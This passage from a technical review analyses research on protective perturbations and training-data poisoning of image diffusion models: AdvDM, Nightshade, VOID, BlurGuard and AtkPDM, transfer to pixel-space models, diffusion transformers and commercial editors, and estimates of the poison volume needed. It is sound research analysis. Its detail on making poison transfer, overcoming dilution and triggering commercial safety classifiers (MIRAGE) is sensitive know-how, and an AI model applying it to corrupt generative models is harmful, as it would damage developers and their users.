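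Xue and Chen used AdvDM's attack, which alters a picture to increase the model's noise-prediction loss. A pixel-space model adds noise directly to the picture, so this loss involves no encoder. The attacker had the weights of the model under attack, so these tests did not involve transfer. Xue and Chen then edited the altered pictures on the same model with SDEdit, which adds noise to a picture and has the model remove it. The table shows how much higher the FID was for these edits than for edits of clean pictures. A larger increase means more damage.

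| Model | Type | Budget of 4 | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | +70 | +134 | +181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | +68 | +134 | +181 |
| DiT | Latent | +36 | +55 | +89 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel-space | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| DeepFloyd stage I | Pixel-space | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepFloyd stage II | Pixel-space | +2 | −3 | +1 |

DiT and Guided Diffusion make the fairest comparison, because both were trained on ImageNet and worked at 256 by 256 pixels. Their denoising networks also differ, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since Stable Diffusion has a U-Net like Guided Diffusion's and was harmed the most.

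The DeepFloyd rows are harder to interpret. A stage I picture has only 12,288 colour values, a 64th as many as a 512 by 512 pixel picture, so the attacker has far fewer values to change within the same budget. Stage II takes a 64 by 64 copy of the picture as a guide. Xue and Chen left that copy unaltered, so the model could still use a clean, if small, version of the picture.

Other measures do show slight effects. With a budget of 16, the LPIPS distance between the edits and the original pictures rose by 0.06 for stage II and 0.05 for Guided Diffusion, compared with 0.26 for DiT and 0.46 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The small increases may only mean that some of the perturbation survived the edit. The comparison doesn't include edits of pictures with added random noise, which would have helped to settle this.

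Xue and Chen also tried two stronger attacks on pixel-space models, one of which they computed through the whole editing process. Neither worked, judging by example pictures. A later version of the paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, reports that attacks adapted to pixel-space models also failed. Yang and colleagues came to a similar view from their own small experiments, and call the denoising network of such models "extremely robust".

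### Robustness to noise

Xue and Chen's explanation is that an encoder can amplify a perturbation before the denoising network receives it, whereas a pixel-space model receives the perturbation at its original size. They add that the pixel-space model receives it mixed with random noise, which the model has been trained to handle at every strength.

Suppose colour values run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 16 allows changes of up to about 0.125. At the step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the training program multiplies both the picture and the noise by about 0.71 before mixing them. The perturbation is then at most 0.09, while the noise has a typical size of 0.71, about eight times as large.

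Training with noise can't fully explain the difference, though, because a latent model's denoising network goes through the same kind of training. The explanation works only if both kinds of denoising network are fairly robust and the encoder makes the latent model vulnerable. Also, a network that can handle random noise may not be able to handle a perturbation designed to mislead it.

### An attack designed for pixel-space models

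Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, attacked the network's internal features instead of its noise prediction. Their method, AtkPDM, looks for an altered picture $x'$ whose features in the middle of the U-Net are as far as possible from those of the original:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[W_2\big(U(x_t),\,U(x'_t)\big)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{\ell}W_2\big(\phi_\ell(x),\,\phi_\ell(x')\big)\le b$$

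$U$ gives the U-Net features of the noisy picture, and $\phi_\ell$ gives the features at layer $\ell$ of a separate object-recognition network. $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which here compares the mean and spread of two sets of features. The limit $b$ therefore restricts how much the picture's features in the recognition network may change, but it doesn't limit the change to individual pixels.

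The main tests covered three pixel-space models, which generate churches, cats and celebrity faces, with 30 pictures for each. Shih and colleagues used CLIP to measure how much each attack disrupted the edits, with lower scores meaning more disruption. AdvDM left the scores at 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99, while AtkPDM reduced them to 0.76, 0.81 and 0.62. Both methods changed the pictures by a root-mean-square of roughly 10 colour steps, so AtkPDM's advantage came from the design of its perturbations, not their overall size. These results are good evidence against the claim that pixel-space models resist every attack.

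AtkPDM's alterations were fairly visible, with LPIPS distances of 0.26 to 0.36 from the originals. A second version, AtkPDM+, searches among pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5's decoder can produce. It reduced the distances to 0.09–0.13 but also weakened the disruption, with scores of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.80.

The evidence for the reply is much weaker on DeepFloyd itself. AtkPDM+ altered the pictures by an LPIPS distance of 0.06, and DeepFloyd's edits of them changed by only 0.10. An older method changed the edits by 0.36, but it altered the pictures by 0.46, which would have been conspicuous. Since the edits did not change much more than the pictures in either case, DeepFloyd may have carried the perturbation into its output while still processing the picture correctly.

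Shih and colleagues say their attack transfers to unseen models, but they describe their experiments as white-box, meaning the attacker has the victim's weights. They also tested the attack only on image edits. Their results therefore show that some pixel-space models have exploitable features, but not whether a poison computed on a latent model would exploit them.

Xue and Chen came closer to testing that kind of transfer. They took pictures with protective perturbations designed for latent models, used DeepFloyd's later stages to repaint them lightly, and then edited the results with a latent model. For AdvDM with a budget of 16, the edits had an FID of 297 without repainting and 161 with it, close to the 166 for unprotected pictures. When a latent model did the repainting instead, the FID was 300.

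DeepFloyd evidently removed the perturbation instead of being misled by it. Resizing may explain part of this, since the procedure first shrinks the picture, and cropping and resizing alone lowered the FID to 210. Xue and Chen did not train DeepFloyd on the altered pictures, so this result doesn't directly contradict Nightshade's either.

### Newer pixel-space models

All these tests used older models, and no published study appears to have attacked or poisoned the pixel-space transformers of 2025 and 2026. According to *Scale as a Modality* (2026), pixel-space diffusion first reached high resolutions through cascades and U-Nets, and single-stage transformers have recently become competitive. DeepFloyd's robustness may not carry over to these transformers, since they have neither its small first stage nor its U-Net.

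The design of models that have no encoder could make them more or less robust to poisoning. The network in *PixelU* (2026) shrinks its internal grid partway through, which removes fine detail and might weaken a perturbation. But it also has direct connections that carry fine detail past this step, so the perturbation could still reach the output.

*Scale as a Modality* also credits these models' progress partly to perceptual losses, which compare the predicted picture with the training picture using the features of another, pretrained network. If a poison misled that network, the model might learn from the wrong features even though it has no autoencoder. This is only a conjecture, but it is a reason to look for pretrained networks in the training program as well as in the finished model. Testers should also be careful with models that Jiang and colleagues trained in latent space before converting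 them to pixels, because a wrong link learned during the latent stage might survive the conversion.

### Nightshade's results on DeepFloyd

Shan and colleagues report that 200 poison images computed on SDXL succeeded 90 per cent of the time on DeepFloyd (88 per cent in another version of the paper). Poison computed on DeepFloyd itself also succeeded 90 per cent of the time, so using a different model apparently did not make the attack less successful. By contrast, when Xue and Chen attacked DeepFloyd with full access to its weights, the attack had little effect.

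The obvious difference is that Shan and colleagues trained the model on altered pictures, while Xue and Chen left its weights unchanged. Training can build up an effect that is too small to matter in a single edit. Nobody appears to have tested the same perturbations both ways on a pixel-space model, so this explanation is still conjecture.

There is also a reason to doubt that it is enough. Suppose the training data for one caption contain pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$, some of them poisoned. From a noisy picture $x_t$, the prediction of the clean picture that minimises the squared error is a weighted average of the training pictures:

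$$\hat{x}(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert_2^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The weights add up to 1, and as the noise decreases, one picture usually dominates the average. Every photograph in a Nightshade attack on "dog" still looks like a dog, so a pixel-space model that fitted its data perfectly would draw slightly grainy dogs. In a latent model, the encoder's outputs take the place of the $x_i$, and the outputs for poisoned photographs can resemble those for photographs of cats.

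Real networks don't fit their data perfectly, and a perturbation might disturb the features they rely on to generalise. But a pixel-space model trains all its layers, so it may be able to correct those features, as happened when Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole classifier.

Shan and colleagues needed 750 mislabelled pictures to reach about 85 per cent on the pretrained models, including DeepFloyd. This makes the Nightshade result even more puzzling, because 200 photographs of dogs did better than 750 photographs of cats at stopping a pixel-space model from drawing dogs. Nightshade's more focused captions may explain some of the difference. Its well-chosen anchor images can't help directly, because the victim model never trains on them.

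**Perturbation budgets.** Nightshade's LPIPS limit of 0.07 may allow some larger pixel changes than a budget of 16. But in Shih and colleagues' test on DeepFloyd, AtkPDM+ altered the pictures by a similar LPIPS distance of 0.06 and had little effect on the edits. This counts somewhat against larger pixel changes as the explanation, although the test used a different attack and involved no training. Training DeepFloyd on Nightshade's poison images with a cap on pixel changes would test the explanation directly.

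DeepFloyd's low-resolution first stage makes the conflict worse, if anything. Shan and colleagues made their poisoned pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and don't say which stage they trained. To train stage I, they would have had to shrink each picture to 64 by 64, which averages each block of 64 pixels into one. If the changes within a block were independent and each was 8 colour steps up or down, the average change would typically be only $8/\sqrt{64}=1$ step. Smooth changes of colour would survive better. If they trained only stage II, the unpoisoned stage I would still generate a small dog for it to enlarge, so a cat would be a strange result. Nobody has published a comparison of poison in the two stages.

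The paper also states that almost all leading generators use latent diffusion, then cites a list of models that includes DeepFloyd. This may just be a loose citation, but it adds to the uncertainty about how the researchers used DeepFloyd.

General damage to the model could raise the untargeted success rate without any cats appearing. This is unlikely for SDXL, because after Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept with 200 images, 1,929 distant concepts had an average failure rate of only 5 per cent. They report no such check for DeepFloyd. The check would also miss damage confined to the attacked word and its neighbours, so the model could still be producing smeared dogs rather than cats.

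Artistic styles can't account for most of the result, even though grain or odd textures might spoil a style more easily than an object. Of the 121 concepts, 30 are styles. If the 90 per cent is an average that counts every concept equally, the attacks on objects must have succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time, even if every attack on a style worked.

**Visible traces of the destination concept** would give DeepFloyd something to learn from without an encoder. An autoencoder's latent is close to a compressed picture, so moving a dog's latent toward a cat's may also move some of the photograph's colours and shapes toward the cat image. People might overlook a faint copy that a model could learn from 200 examples. Nobody appears to have tested this on Nightshade's images, but the test requires no training, only calculating $q$ with pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels in place of an encoder's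 features. A value near 0 would make visible traces an unlikely explanation for success on stage I. A clearly positive value would make them more plausible, though only training could show whether they are strong enough.

A small training experiment on DeepFloyd's first stage could separate most of these explanations. The tester would continue training four copies with the same captions and clean data, adding 200 Nightshade images to the first, the unaltered photographs to the second, photographs with randomised perturbations to the third and the anchor images to the fourth. If the Nightshade copy produced cats when prompted for dogs, the poison would have transferred the destination concept to a model without an encoder. If it produced smears, the tester would check whether the randomised perturbations caused them too. If it produced ordinary dogs while the copy trained on anchor images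 produced cats, the published success rate would probably depend on some detail of how Shan and colleagues trained or scored DeepFloyd.

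## Testing newer architectures and commercial systems

Nightshade's four victim models date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a diffusion transformer. Researchers have since computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 and tested them on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the FLUX models and commercial services. But nearly all of this work tests protective perturbations in editing or fine-tuning, not the poisoning of a base model.

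These tests can still show whether a perturbation computed on an old encoder disturbs a model with a newer one. If it doesn't, Nightshade's poison would have little effect on that model.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and a face-swapping model

Compressing or repainting a picture tends to remove protective perturbations, a weakness that Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) try to fix in *BlurGuard*. They attribute the weakness to the perturbations' fine grain, which stands out from the smoother variation of a natural photograph. Their method attacks the encoder as PhotoGuard does, but it also blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each region, so that the altered picture has roughly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the original.

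The researchers computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a budget of 16, for 80 photographs of animals and objects. They then edited the photographs with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which are diffusion transformers trained with flow matching. Both use 16-channel encoders that differ from the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before editing, the researchers tried seven ways of cleaning the altered photographs, and they used the result from whichever left the least disruption. For comparison, they also computed perturbations directly on each of the two newer models. The table gives the FID between edits of the altered and original photographs, where a higher number means more disruption.

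| Perturbation | Computed on 1.4, tested on 3.5 | Computed and tested on 3.5 | Computed on 1.4, tested on FLUX.1 | Computed and tested on FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 112.6 | 121.6 | 72.6 | 80.2 |
| AdvDM | 98.3 | 116.4 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
| Mist | 120.2 | 118.9 | 63.6 | 84.1 |
| SDS | 102.1 | 119.2 | 58.6 | 81.7 |
| BlurGuard | 117.7 | 125.3 | 74.3 | 85.2 |

On average, the transferred perturbations reached 92 per cent of the same-model FID on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 82 per cent on FLUX.1. A shared encoder can't explain this. These results and Glaze's tests on separately trained encoders are some of the best evidence that a perturbation can disturb a model whose encoder the attacker never used.

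The percentages are probably too high, because Kim and colleagues report no transfer results for unprotected pictures or random noise as a baseline. Cleaning changes a picture even if it has no perturbation. When Zhao and colleagues cleaned unprotected pictures in five ways and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FIDs ranged from 14 to 38. If unprotected pictures scored 40 on FLUX.1, BlurGuard would retain 76 per cent of its effect instead of 87, and SDS 45 per cent instead of 72. The 40 is only an illustration, since FIDs from sets of different sizes aren't strictly comparable.

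Four of the five perturbations also had higher FIDs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on the surrogate, version 1.4. PhotoGuard, for instance, scored 113 on version 3.5 and 92 on version 1.4. A perturbation is unlikely to work better on a model it was not designed for, so edits by version 3.5 probably vary more regardless of the input. This makes FIDs from different victim models hard to compare.

Some of the older methods' apparent transfer may come from larger visible changes to the photographs. PhotoGuard's perturbations changed the photographs by an LPIPS distance of 0.34 when computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but by only 0.24 when computed on version 3.5 and 0.21 on FLUX.1. The other older methods show the same tendency. BlurGuard's perturbations were slightly smaller when computed on the old model, at 0.21 compared with 0.25 on version 3.5 and 0.23 on FLUX.1. This makes its transfer result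 more convincing than Mist's, even though Mist had the higher FID on version 3.5. BlurGuard doesn't clearly transfer better than the older methods, but it caused similar disruption with less visible changes.

The same team tested SimSwap, a face-swapping model that is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. BlurGuard had an FID of 32 on SimSwap, compared with 14 to 25 for the other methods, and the researchers describe the perturbations as remaining effective. But the swapped faces differed from those made with clean pictures by an LPIPS distance of only 0.03, the same amount by which the perturbation had changed the input pictures. SimSwap may just have carried a faint alteration into its output, in which case the result is not evidence that GANs and diffusion models share features.

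### VOID and the "generative consensus"

Qiu and colleagues argue that VOID, the protective perturbation that makes an encoder's latents more random, transfers because it targets an "intrinsic generative consensus shared across diffusion models".

Besides the encoder, VOID attacks classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making pictures follow their captions. At each step, the program predicts the noise once with the caption and once without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. VOID looks for a perturbation that increases the encoder's spread $\sigma$ and flattens this difference, written $\Delta_t$:

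$$\max_{\delta}\ \lambda\sum_i\sigma_i(x+\delta)-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{sd}(\Delta_t)\big],\qquad \Delta_t=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

The first term sums the spread over all the numbers in the latent. In the second, sd is the standard deviation of the entries of $\Delta_t$, and $\varnothing$ is an empty caption. The weight $\lambda$ is 10.

Qiu and colleagues computed the perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 8. They tested it on models including DreamShaper, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned by its user community, and a latent consistency model (LCM), which generates pictures in a few steps because it learned to imitate a slower model. They also tested two transformer editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein. The table compares VOID with random noise and two earlier methods, Smooth and ACE. Smooth focuses on the noisier steps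 of diffusion, and ACE works mainly against fine-tuning. The first four rows give FIDs for SDEdit.

| Model tested | Random noise | Smooth | ACE | VOID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.5 | 121.3 | 24.8 | 299.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | – | 108.2 | – | 301.2 |
| DreamShaper | – | 63.7 | – | 310.1 |
| LCM | – | 86.7 | – | 304.0 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 7.6 | 27.6 | 12.4 | 105.3 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 11.1 | 19.9 | 7.3 | 86.6 |

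VOID disrupts the four Stable Diffusion models about equally, and the claim about a consensus rests on this result. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have the same image encoder, and DreamShaper and LCM probably kept it. Qiu and colleagues say the models differ in text encoders, community fine-tuning and distillation, none of which requires a new image encoder. A perturbation that scrambles the image encoder's output would disrupt all four models about equally without any consensus among their denoising networks.

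The paper's own breakdown of the method supports this simpler explanation. With only the encoder term, the FID was 366 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 370 on LCM. Adding the guidance term raised these to 385 and 398. The guidance term helps, but the encoder term alone accounts for most of the disruption. (The finished version scores lower, at 334 and 332, because it also confines the changes to places where people are less likely to notice them.)

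*Adversarial Attacks for Good (2026)*, a survey of protective perturbations, classifies tests between models known to share a lineage as gray-box, a category between full access to the victim model and no access. By that standard, VOID's four Stable Diffusion results are gray-box, and its two FLUX results are more informative.

On the FLUX models, VOID clearly did more than random noise. With noise as the baseline, VOID's effect was about 33 per cent as large on FLUX.1 Kontext as on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and about 26 per cent as large on FLUX.2 Klein. For Smooth, the figures were 18 and 8 per cent. Qiu and colleagues did not compute VOID using a FLUX model, so it is unknown how much of the achievable effect transferred.

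The damage also looked different. Stable Diffusion's edits turned into noise, whereas FLUX's mainly showed shifted colours and distorted content. This suggests that VOID does not exploit something common to all diffusion models, since both would then presumably fail in the same way. The FLUX encoders may instead respond to the perturbation to some extent without producing the extreme randomness that the attack relies on. Another possible explanation is that some editing programs use only the encoder's mean and ignore its spread, which would remove much of the intended effect. Comparing the mean and spread from the FLUX encoders before and after the perturbation would show which explanation is right.

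One result suggests that VOID doesn't need an exact match with the encoder. Qiu and colleagues simulated an opponent who retrains the whole editing pipeline, including the encoder, to reconstruct the protected picture. The FID fell from 299 to 247 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 301 to 199 on version 2.1, but the edits were still badly blurred. However, the retraining started from the original weights, so this is a much smaller change than switching to an encoder that another company trained from scratch.

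VOID's tests with training come closer to poisoning, but they cover only the Stable Diffusion models. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned version 1.5 on protected pictures, the FID for the protected concepts rose from 24 to 415, while the FID for unrelated concepts rose only from 19.5 to 19.9. The damage was concentrated on the protected concepts, as a poisoner would want, but the model produced noise instead of a chosen replacement.

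### A preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* includes a smaller test of a U-Net perturbation on a transformer, Stable Diffusion 3. The "h-space" is the middle block of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which represents the overall content of a picture. The researchers computed the perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a perturbation budget of only 4. In their user study, people could not reliably identify the altered pictures at that budget. On Stable Diffusion 3, the perturbation distorted faces, especially the eyes, and changed the style of artworks.

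The researchers call these results "not yet conclusive", and they published example images for this test but no scores. Stable Diffusion 3 has no U-Net, and so no h-space to attack. If the effect is real, the perturbation would have to work through some other part of the model, and the encoder is an obvious candidate. But a few examples can't rule out ordinary variation between fine-tuned models, and a random-noise control is especially important for a transferred effect at a budget of 4.

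### Commercial editors

Zhao and colleagues found almost the opposite when they gave protected pictures to five editors from other developers (Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro). They used their six perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and didn't clean the pictures before uploading them. According to the paper, every editor followed instructions about as well as it did on unprotected pictures.

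The published evidence is a few example images from two editing tasks. In one, the image editors had to move a kitten indoors and seat it on a table. In the other, they had to put a cap on a cartoon girl and turn a lake into grass. Zhao and colleagues did not score these edits or repeat them. If a perturbation spoiled one edit in five, two independent edits would both look fine 64 per cent of the time, so examples like these can rule out reliable protection but not occasional damage.

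OpenAI describes the image generator in ChatGPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. The test therefore included at least one generator that isn't a conventional diffusion model. But the same perturbations also failed on Step1X-Edit, which is a diffusion transformer, so nothing suggests that the autoregressive design caused the failure. The companies that run the closed services can change the model or how they prepare uploaded pictures, so the result may not hold for the current versions.

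*MIRAGE (2026)* supports the negative result with tests on three commercial services. Earlier protections had very low success rates on OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The paper's own method succeeded close to 90 per cent of the time, but it works by making the services refuse the edit. It uses several open models that turn pictures into lists of features to compute a perturbation that makes a harmless photograph resemble content the services prohibit.

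When an altered picture triggers a commercial service's safety classifier, the attack has transferred, since the attacker never sees that classifier, but the generator may never process the picture. A success rate that counts any failed edit as a success would not distinguish a refusal from a ruined picture. The difference matters for poisoning because a company that filters its training data with a similar classifier might discard the picture, and then the model could not learn from it. Tests on closed services should therefore report refusals separately.

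### Cleaning a picture with a second transformer

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether protections made for one transformer work against another. They adapted PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist to Step1X-Edit and used that model both to compute the perturbations and to edit the pictures. The perturbations disrupted the edits, so transformers can be vulnerable when the attacker has their weights.

The researchers then cleaned the pictures before editing them. They added random noise to each picture to break up the perturbation, then removed noise with EditorClean, a version of FLUX.1 that they fine-tuned for this purpose. For comparison, they tried JPEG compression and GridPure, which repaints overlapping patches with a U-Net diffusion model. The table gives the FID between edits of protected and unprotected pictures on Step1X-Edit.

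| Cleaning method | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117.9 | 125.5 | 124.5 |
| JPEG compression | 84.6 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
| GridPure | 84.2 | 75.8 | 74.9 |
| EditorClean | 56.9 | 53.1 | 51.7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that perturbations made for one transformer transfer poorly to another. Their experiment doesn't test that directly, because they trained FLUX.1 to remove noise and measured the failure of a different editor. A direct test would compute perturbations on Step1X-Edit, then edit the perturbed pictures with an ordinary FLUX.1 model without cleaning them first.

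They also see GridPure's success as confirmation that a different architecture helps remove perturbations. But JPEG compression, which uses no neural network, worked almost as well as GridPure. The U-Net also cleaned the transformer's perturbations worse than another transformer did, when it should have done better if architectural difference were the main cause. EditorClean's training is a more likely reason for its lead.

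Zhao and colleagues then checked whether cleaned pictures were safe to train on. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures protected with a budget of 8, with and without cleaning, and used a classifier to measure the share of generated pictures that showed the right subject. Cleaning with EditorClean raised that share from 35 to 61 per cent for pictures protected with Mist, and from 24 to 61 per cent for those protected with PhotoGuard. The share for unprotected pictures was 59 per cent, so the cleaned pictures were no longer harmful as training data. The uncleaned ones clearly were, so a company that trains on scraped pictures without cleaning them first would not benefit from FLUX.1's ability to remove the perturbation.

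### Why the results differ

Kim and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist and SDS, with the same budget and nearly the same surrogate. These methods disrupted Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 in Kim and colleagues' tests, but apparently had little effect on five other editors in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Besides using different models, the two studies edited images and measured damage in different ways.

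Kim and colleagues used image-to-image editing, which starts from a noisy version of the picture's latent, so any error in the latent carries into the edit. Newer editors often work differently. *Copying As Defense (2026)* describes how FLUX.1 Kontext, Step1X-Edit and FIBO Edit process the reference picture, the instruction and the new picture together. The new picture starts from noise, and the network can use only the relevant parts of the reference, which could reduce the effect of a perturbation.

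The FLUX results in the VOID paper fit this explanation. Smooth and ACE did only slightly better than random noise on FLUX.1 Kontext, and ACE scored below noise on FLUX.2 Klein. ACE had little effect on SDEdit even on its surrogate, so its failure on FLUX is weak evidence about transfer, but Smooth had a strong effect on its surrogate and lost most of it on FLUX. For older methods, Qiu and colleagues' numbers are largely consistent with Zhao and colleagues' example images.

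The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. FID and LPIPS compare the edit of an altered picture with the edit of the clean original, so a shift in colour or a differently furnished room affects the scores even if the instruction was carried out perfectly. Zhao and colleagues judged the commercial edits by whether they followed the instruction with comparable quality. Edits could pass that test and still have a noticeable FID, especially in experiments where nobody measured the FID that harmless alterations would produce.

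The newer methods' perturbations may also be harder to remove because they rely less on fine grain. After Gaussian smoothing, VOID's FID for SDEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 299 to 162, while Smooth's fell from 121 to 26. Commercial services may resize or compress uploads before editing them, which could remove an older perturbation before the image reaches the generator. A tester then couldn't tell from the attack's failure whether the generator's features resemble the surrogate's.

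*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize (2026)* measured how much downscaling alone weakens protective perturbations. After downscaling, existing protections changed the edits made by three FLUX.2 models by an LPIPS distance of at most 0.097 in the worst case. Accounting for resizing when computing the perturbations raised the best existing method to between 0.17 and 0.19. A new method, SRIM, reached 0.46 on the smallest model, FLUX.2 Klein 4B, and 0.45 and 0.39 on the two larger ones. Developers also routinely resize images when preparing training data. If poison fails after resizing even when it was computed on the victim model, resizing is a more likely cause of the failure than the change of model.

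### Success within new model families

SRIM's results on the three FLUX.2 models are evidence of transfer, but only within one family. *VETO (2026)* reports similar transfer for perturbations computed on a quantized FLUX.2, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. The perturbations still worked on versions with other precisions, a distilled version, versions fine-tuned for a style, and the smaller Klein 4B. The Klein 4B result is the most interesting of the four because Klein 4B is not a direct descendant of the quantized model, but the two models may still have the same encoder.

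Modern editors can also share other components. Many use a vision-language model, a network that processes pictures and text together, to interpret the source picture and the instruction. *DiE-VL (2026)* describes a perturbation computed entirely on such a model, without access to any generator's weights. It is meant to work on every editor that uses the same vision-language model, even if their generators differ. If it did, the attack would appear to transfer between architectures, although the attacked component would be the same in each editor.

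This kind of sharing may matter less for poisoning, because a vision-language model that interprets the source picture for an edit doesn't necessarily process the pictures a generator trains on. The model could still affect training if developers use it to write or check captions, but the attack would then change the caption, not the picture's latent.

### From disrupted edits to poisoned transformers

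None of these experiments trains a diffusion transformer's base model on poisoned images. The main uncertainty is whether poison computed on an older encoder also moves a newer encoder's latents toward the destination concept.

Mist would be easy to check first because its target is a recognisable pattern. If Stable Diffusion 3.5's edits of Mist-protected pictures contain traces of that pattern, the perturbation has probably moved the new model's latents in the intended direction. If the edits are only blurred or discoloured, the perturbation has caused damage without transferring its target. A tester can also calculate $q$, the share of the intended shift that survives in the new encoder, by using the target pattern in place of the cat image.

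A clearly positive $q$ would justify a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights are public. One copy would be trained further on Nightshade images computed on version 1.5, and a second on the unaltered anchor images, as an upper reference for the effect. If only the second copy learned to draw cats for "dog", the new encoder would probably be the obstacle, and the transformer could be ruled out.

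## How training data, captions and training method change the result

A poison can fail on a victim model in two ways that a success rate doesn't distinguish. The perturbation may fail to mislead the victim's encoder. Or it may mislead the encoder, but the victim doesn't learn or keep the false association because its training includes too many clean pictures, replaces the poison's caption, or continues on clean data for long enough. Only a failure to mislead the encoder is evidence about whether the victim and the model used to make the poison have similar features.

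A rough formula keeps the two apart. Suppose that poison computed on the victim itself works once it equals a share $k$ of the $n$ clean pictures related to the attacked word. If each transferred poison image has only a fraction $r$ of that strength, the attacker needs about

$$m=\frac{k\,n}{r}$$

poison images. The match between the two models' features affects $r$, and the amount of clean data affects $n$.

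### Concept sparsity

Most words appear with only a small share of a training set's pictures, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. They measured it by word frequency, the share of captions that contain the word, and by semantic frequency, which also counts captions with related words, such as "puppy" for "dog". Semantic frequency better predicted how easily mislabelled poison could corrupt a word. In LAION-Aesthetic, more than 92 per cent of concepts have a semantic frequency below 0.2 per cent.

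To estimate $k$, the researchers added clean pictures to the training set of LD-CC, the model they trained from scratch. The number of poison images needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose linearly with the number of related clean pictures, and was on average 2 per cent of that number. The table applies this percentage to five of the words the researchers list, assuming a model trained from scratch on all 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic.

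| Word | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Related pictures | 2 per cent of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,640 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 5.9 million | 118,000 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

The words "fantasy" and "sculpture" are about equally common, but poisoning "sculpture" would take about 20 times as much poison because it has so many related pictures. An attack that has to transfer to another model needs even more. Poison from LD-CC had perhaps a quarter of the usual strength per image against SDXL, and at that strength, poisoning "fantasy" would take about 22,600 images instead of 5,640.

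These are extrapolations from a training set hundreds of times smaller, and the 2 per cent may be too low. LD-CC had an average of 2,260 related clean images per concept, so at 2 per cent, 45 poison images should have been enough for 90 per cent success. In the paper's main tests, 50 poison images achieved only 70 to 80 per cent.

### Training from scratch, continued training and fine-tuning

The 2 per cent figure doesn't directly apply to continued training. Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd had learned each concept from about 986,000 clean pictures, and 2 per cent of that is almost 20,000. But 100 to 200 poison images were enough, because continued training didn't reuse the old pictures. The poison had to overcome both what the weights had retained from those pictures and the effect of the clean pictures in the new data, probably only one or two hundred per concept.

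If a company added 100 million new images and related ones were as common as in LD-CC, about 226,000 clean images would relate to each concept. Two hundred poison images would be less than 0.1 per cent of that number. Nightshade could fail in such an update even if its features transferred perfectly.

Later clean training weakens the poison, though slowly in the one published test. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it on clean data only. After 200,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 84 per cent of the time. But only about 450 of those images would have been related to the attacked concept, slightly fewer than the 500 poison images. The effect therefore outlasted a small update, but a large one could still remove it.

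Damage from many simultaneous attacks is harder to undo. Ding and colleagues took a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 poisoned concepts and trained it further on clean pairs. The share of its pictures that matched their prompts rose from 57 to 70 per cent after 10,000 pairs, but only to 73 per cent after 30,000. The figure for an unpoisoned model was 90 per cent. They conclude that going back to an earlier clean copy is probably more efficient.

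It is not clear whether training from scratch makes a model more or less vulnerable to this general damage. In the Nightshade paper, poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each reduced SDXL's ability to match prompts to about the level that LD-CC, which was trained from scratch, reached after 500 concepts were poisoned. LD-CC may have held up better because poison made up only 5 per cent of its new data, compared with about 20 per cent of SDXL's.

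When a model is fine-tuned on a few pictures, most or all of them altered, clean pictures hardly dilute the poison, so dilution is unlikely to explain why a perturbation fails. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful test of the encoder, but a poor guide to how much poison a base model would need. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that most attacks on image generators target supervised fine-tuning or earlier stages, so there is also little evidence on what happens to poison in later stages of development.

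### Poisoning as a disturbance of cross-attention

Ding and colleagues also developed a theory of how a generator learns from poisoned pairs. It models cross-attention, the U-Net's link between words and parts of the picture, as the simpler problem of matching points on a map of texts to points on a map of images. Each training pair gives the model one correct match, or one wrong match if the pair is poisoned.

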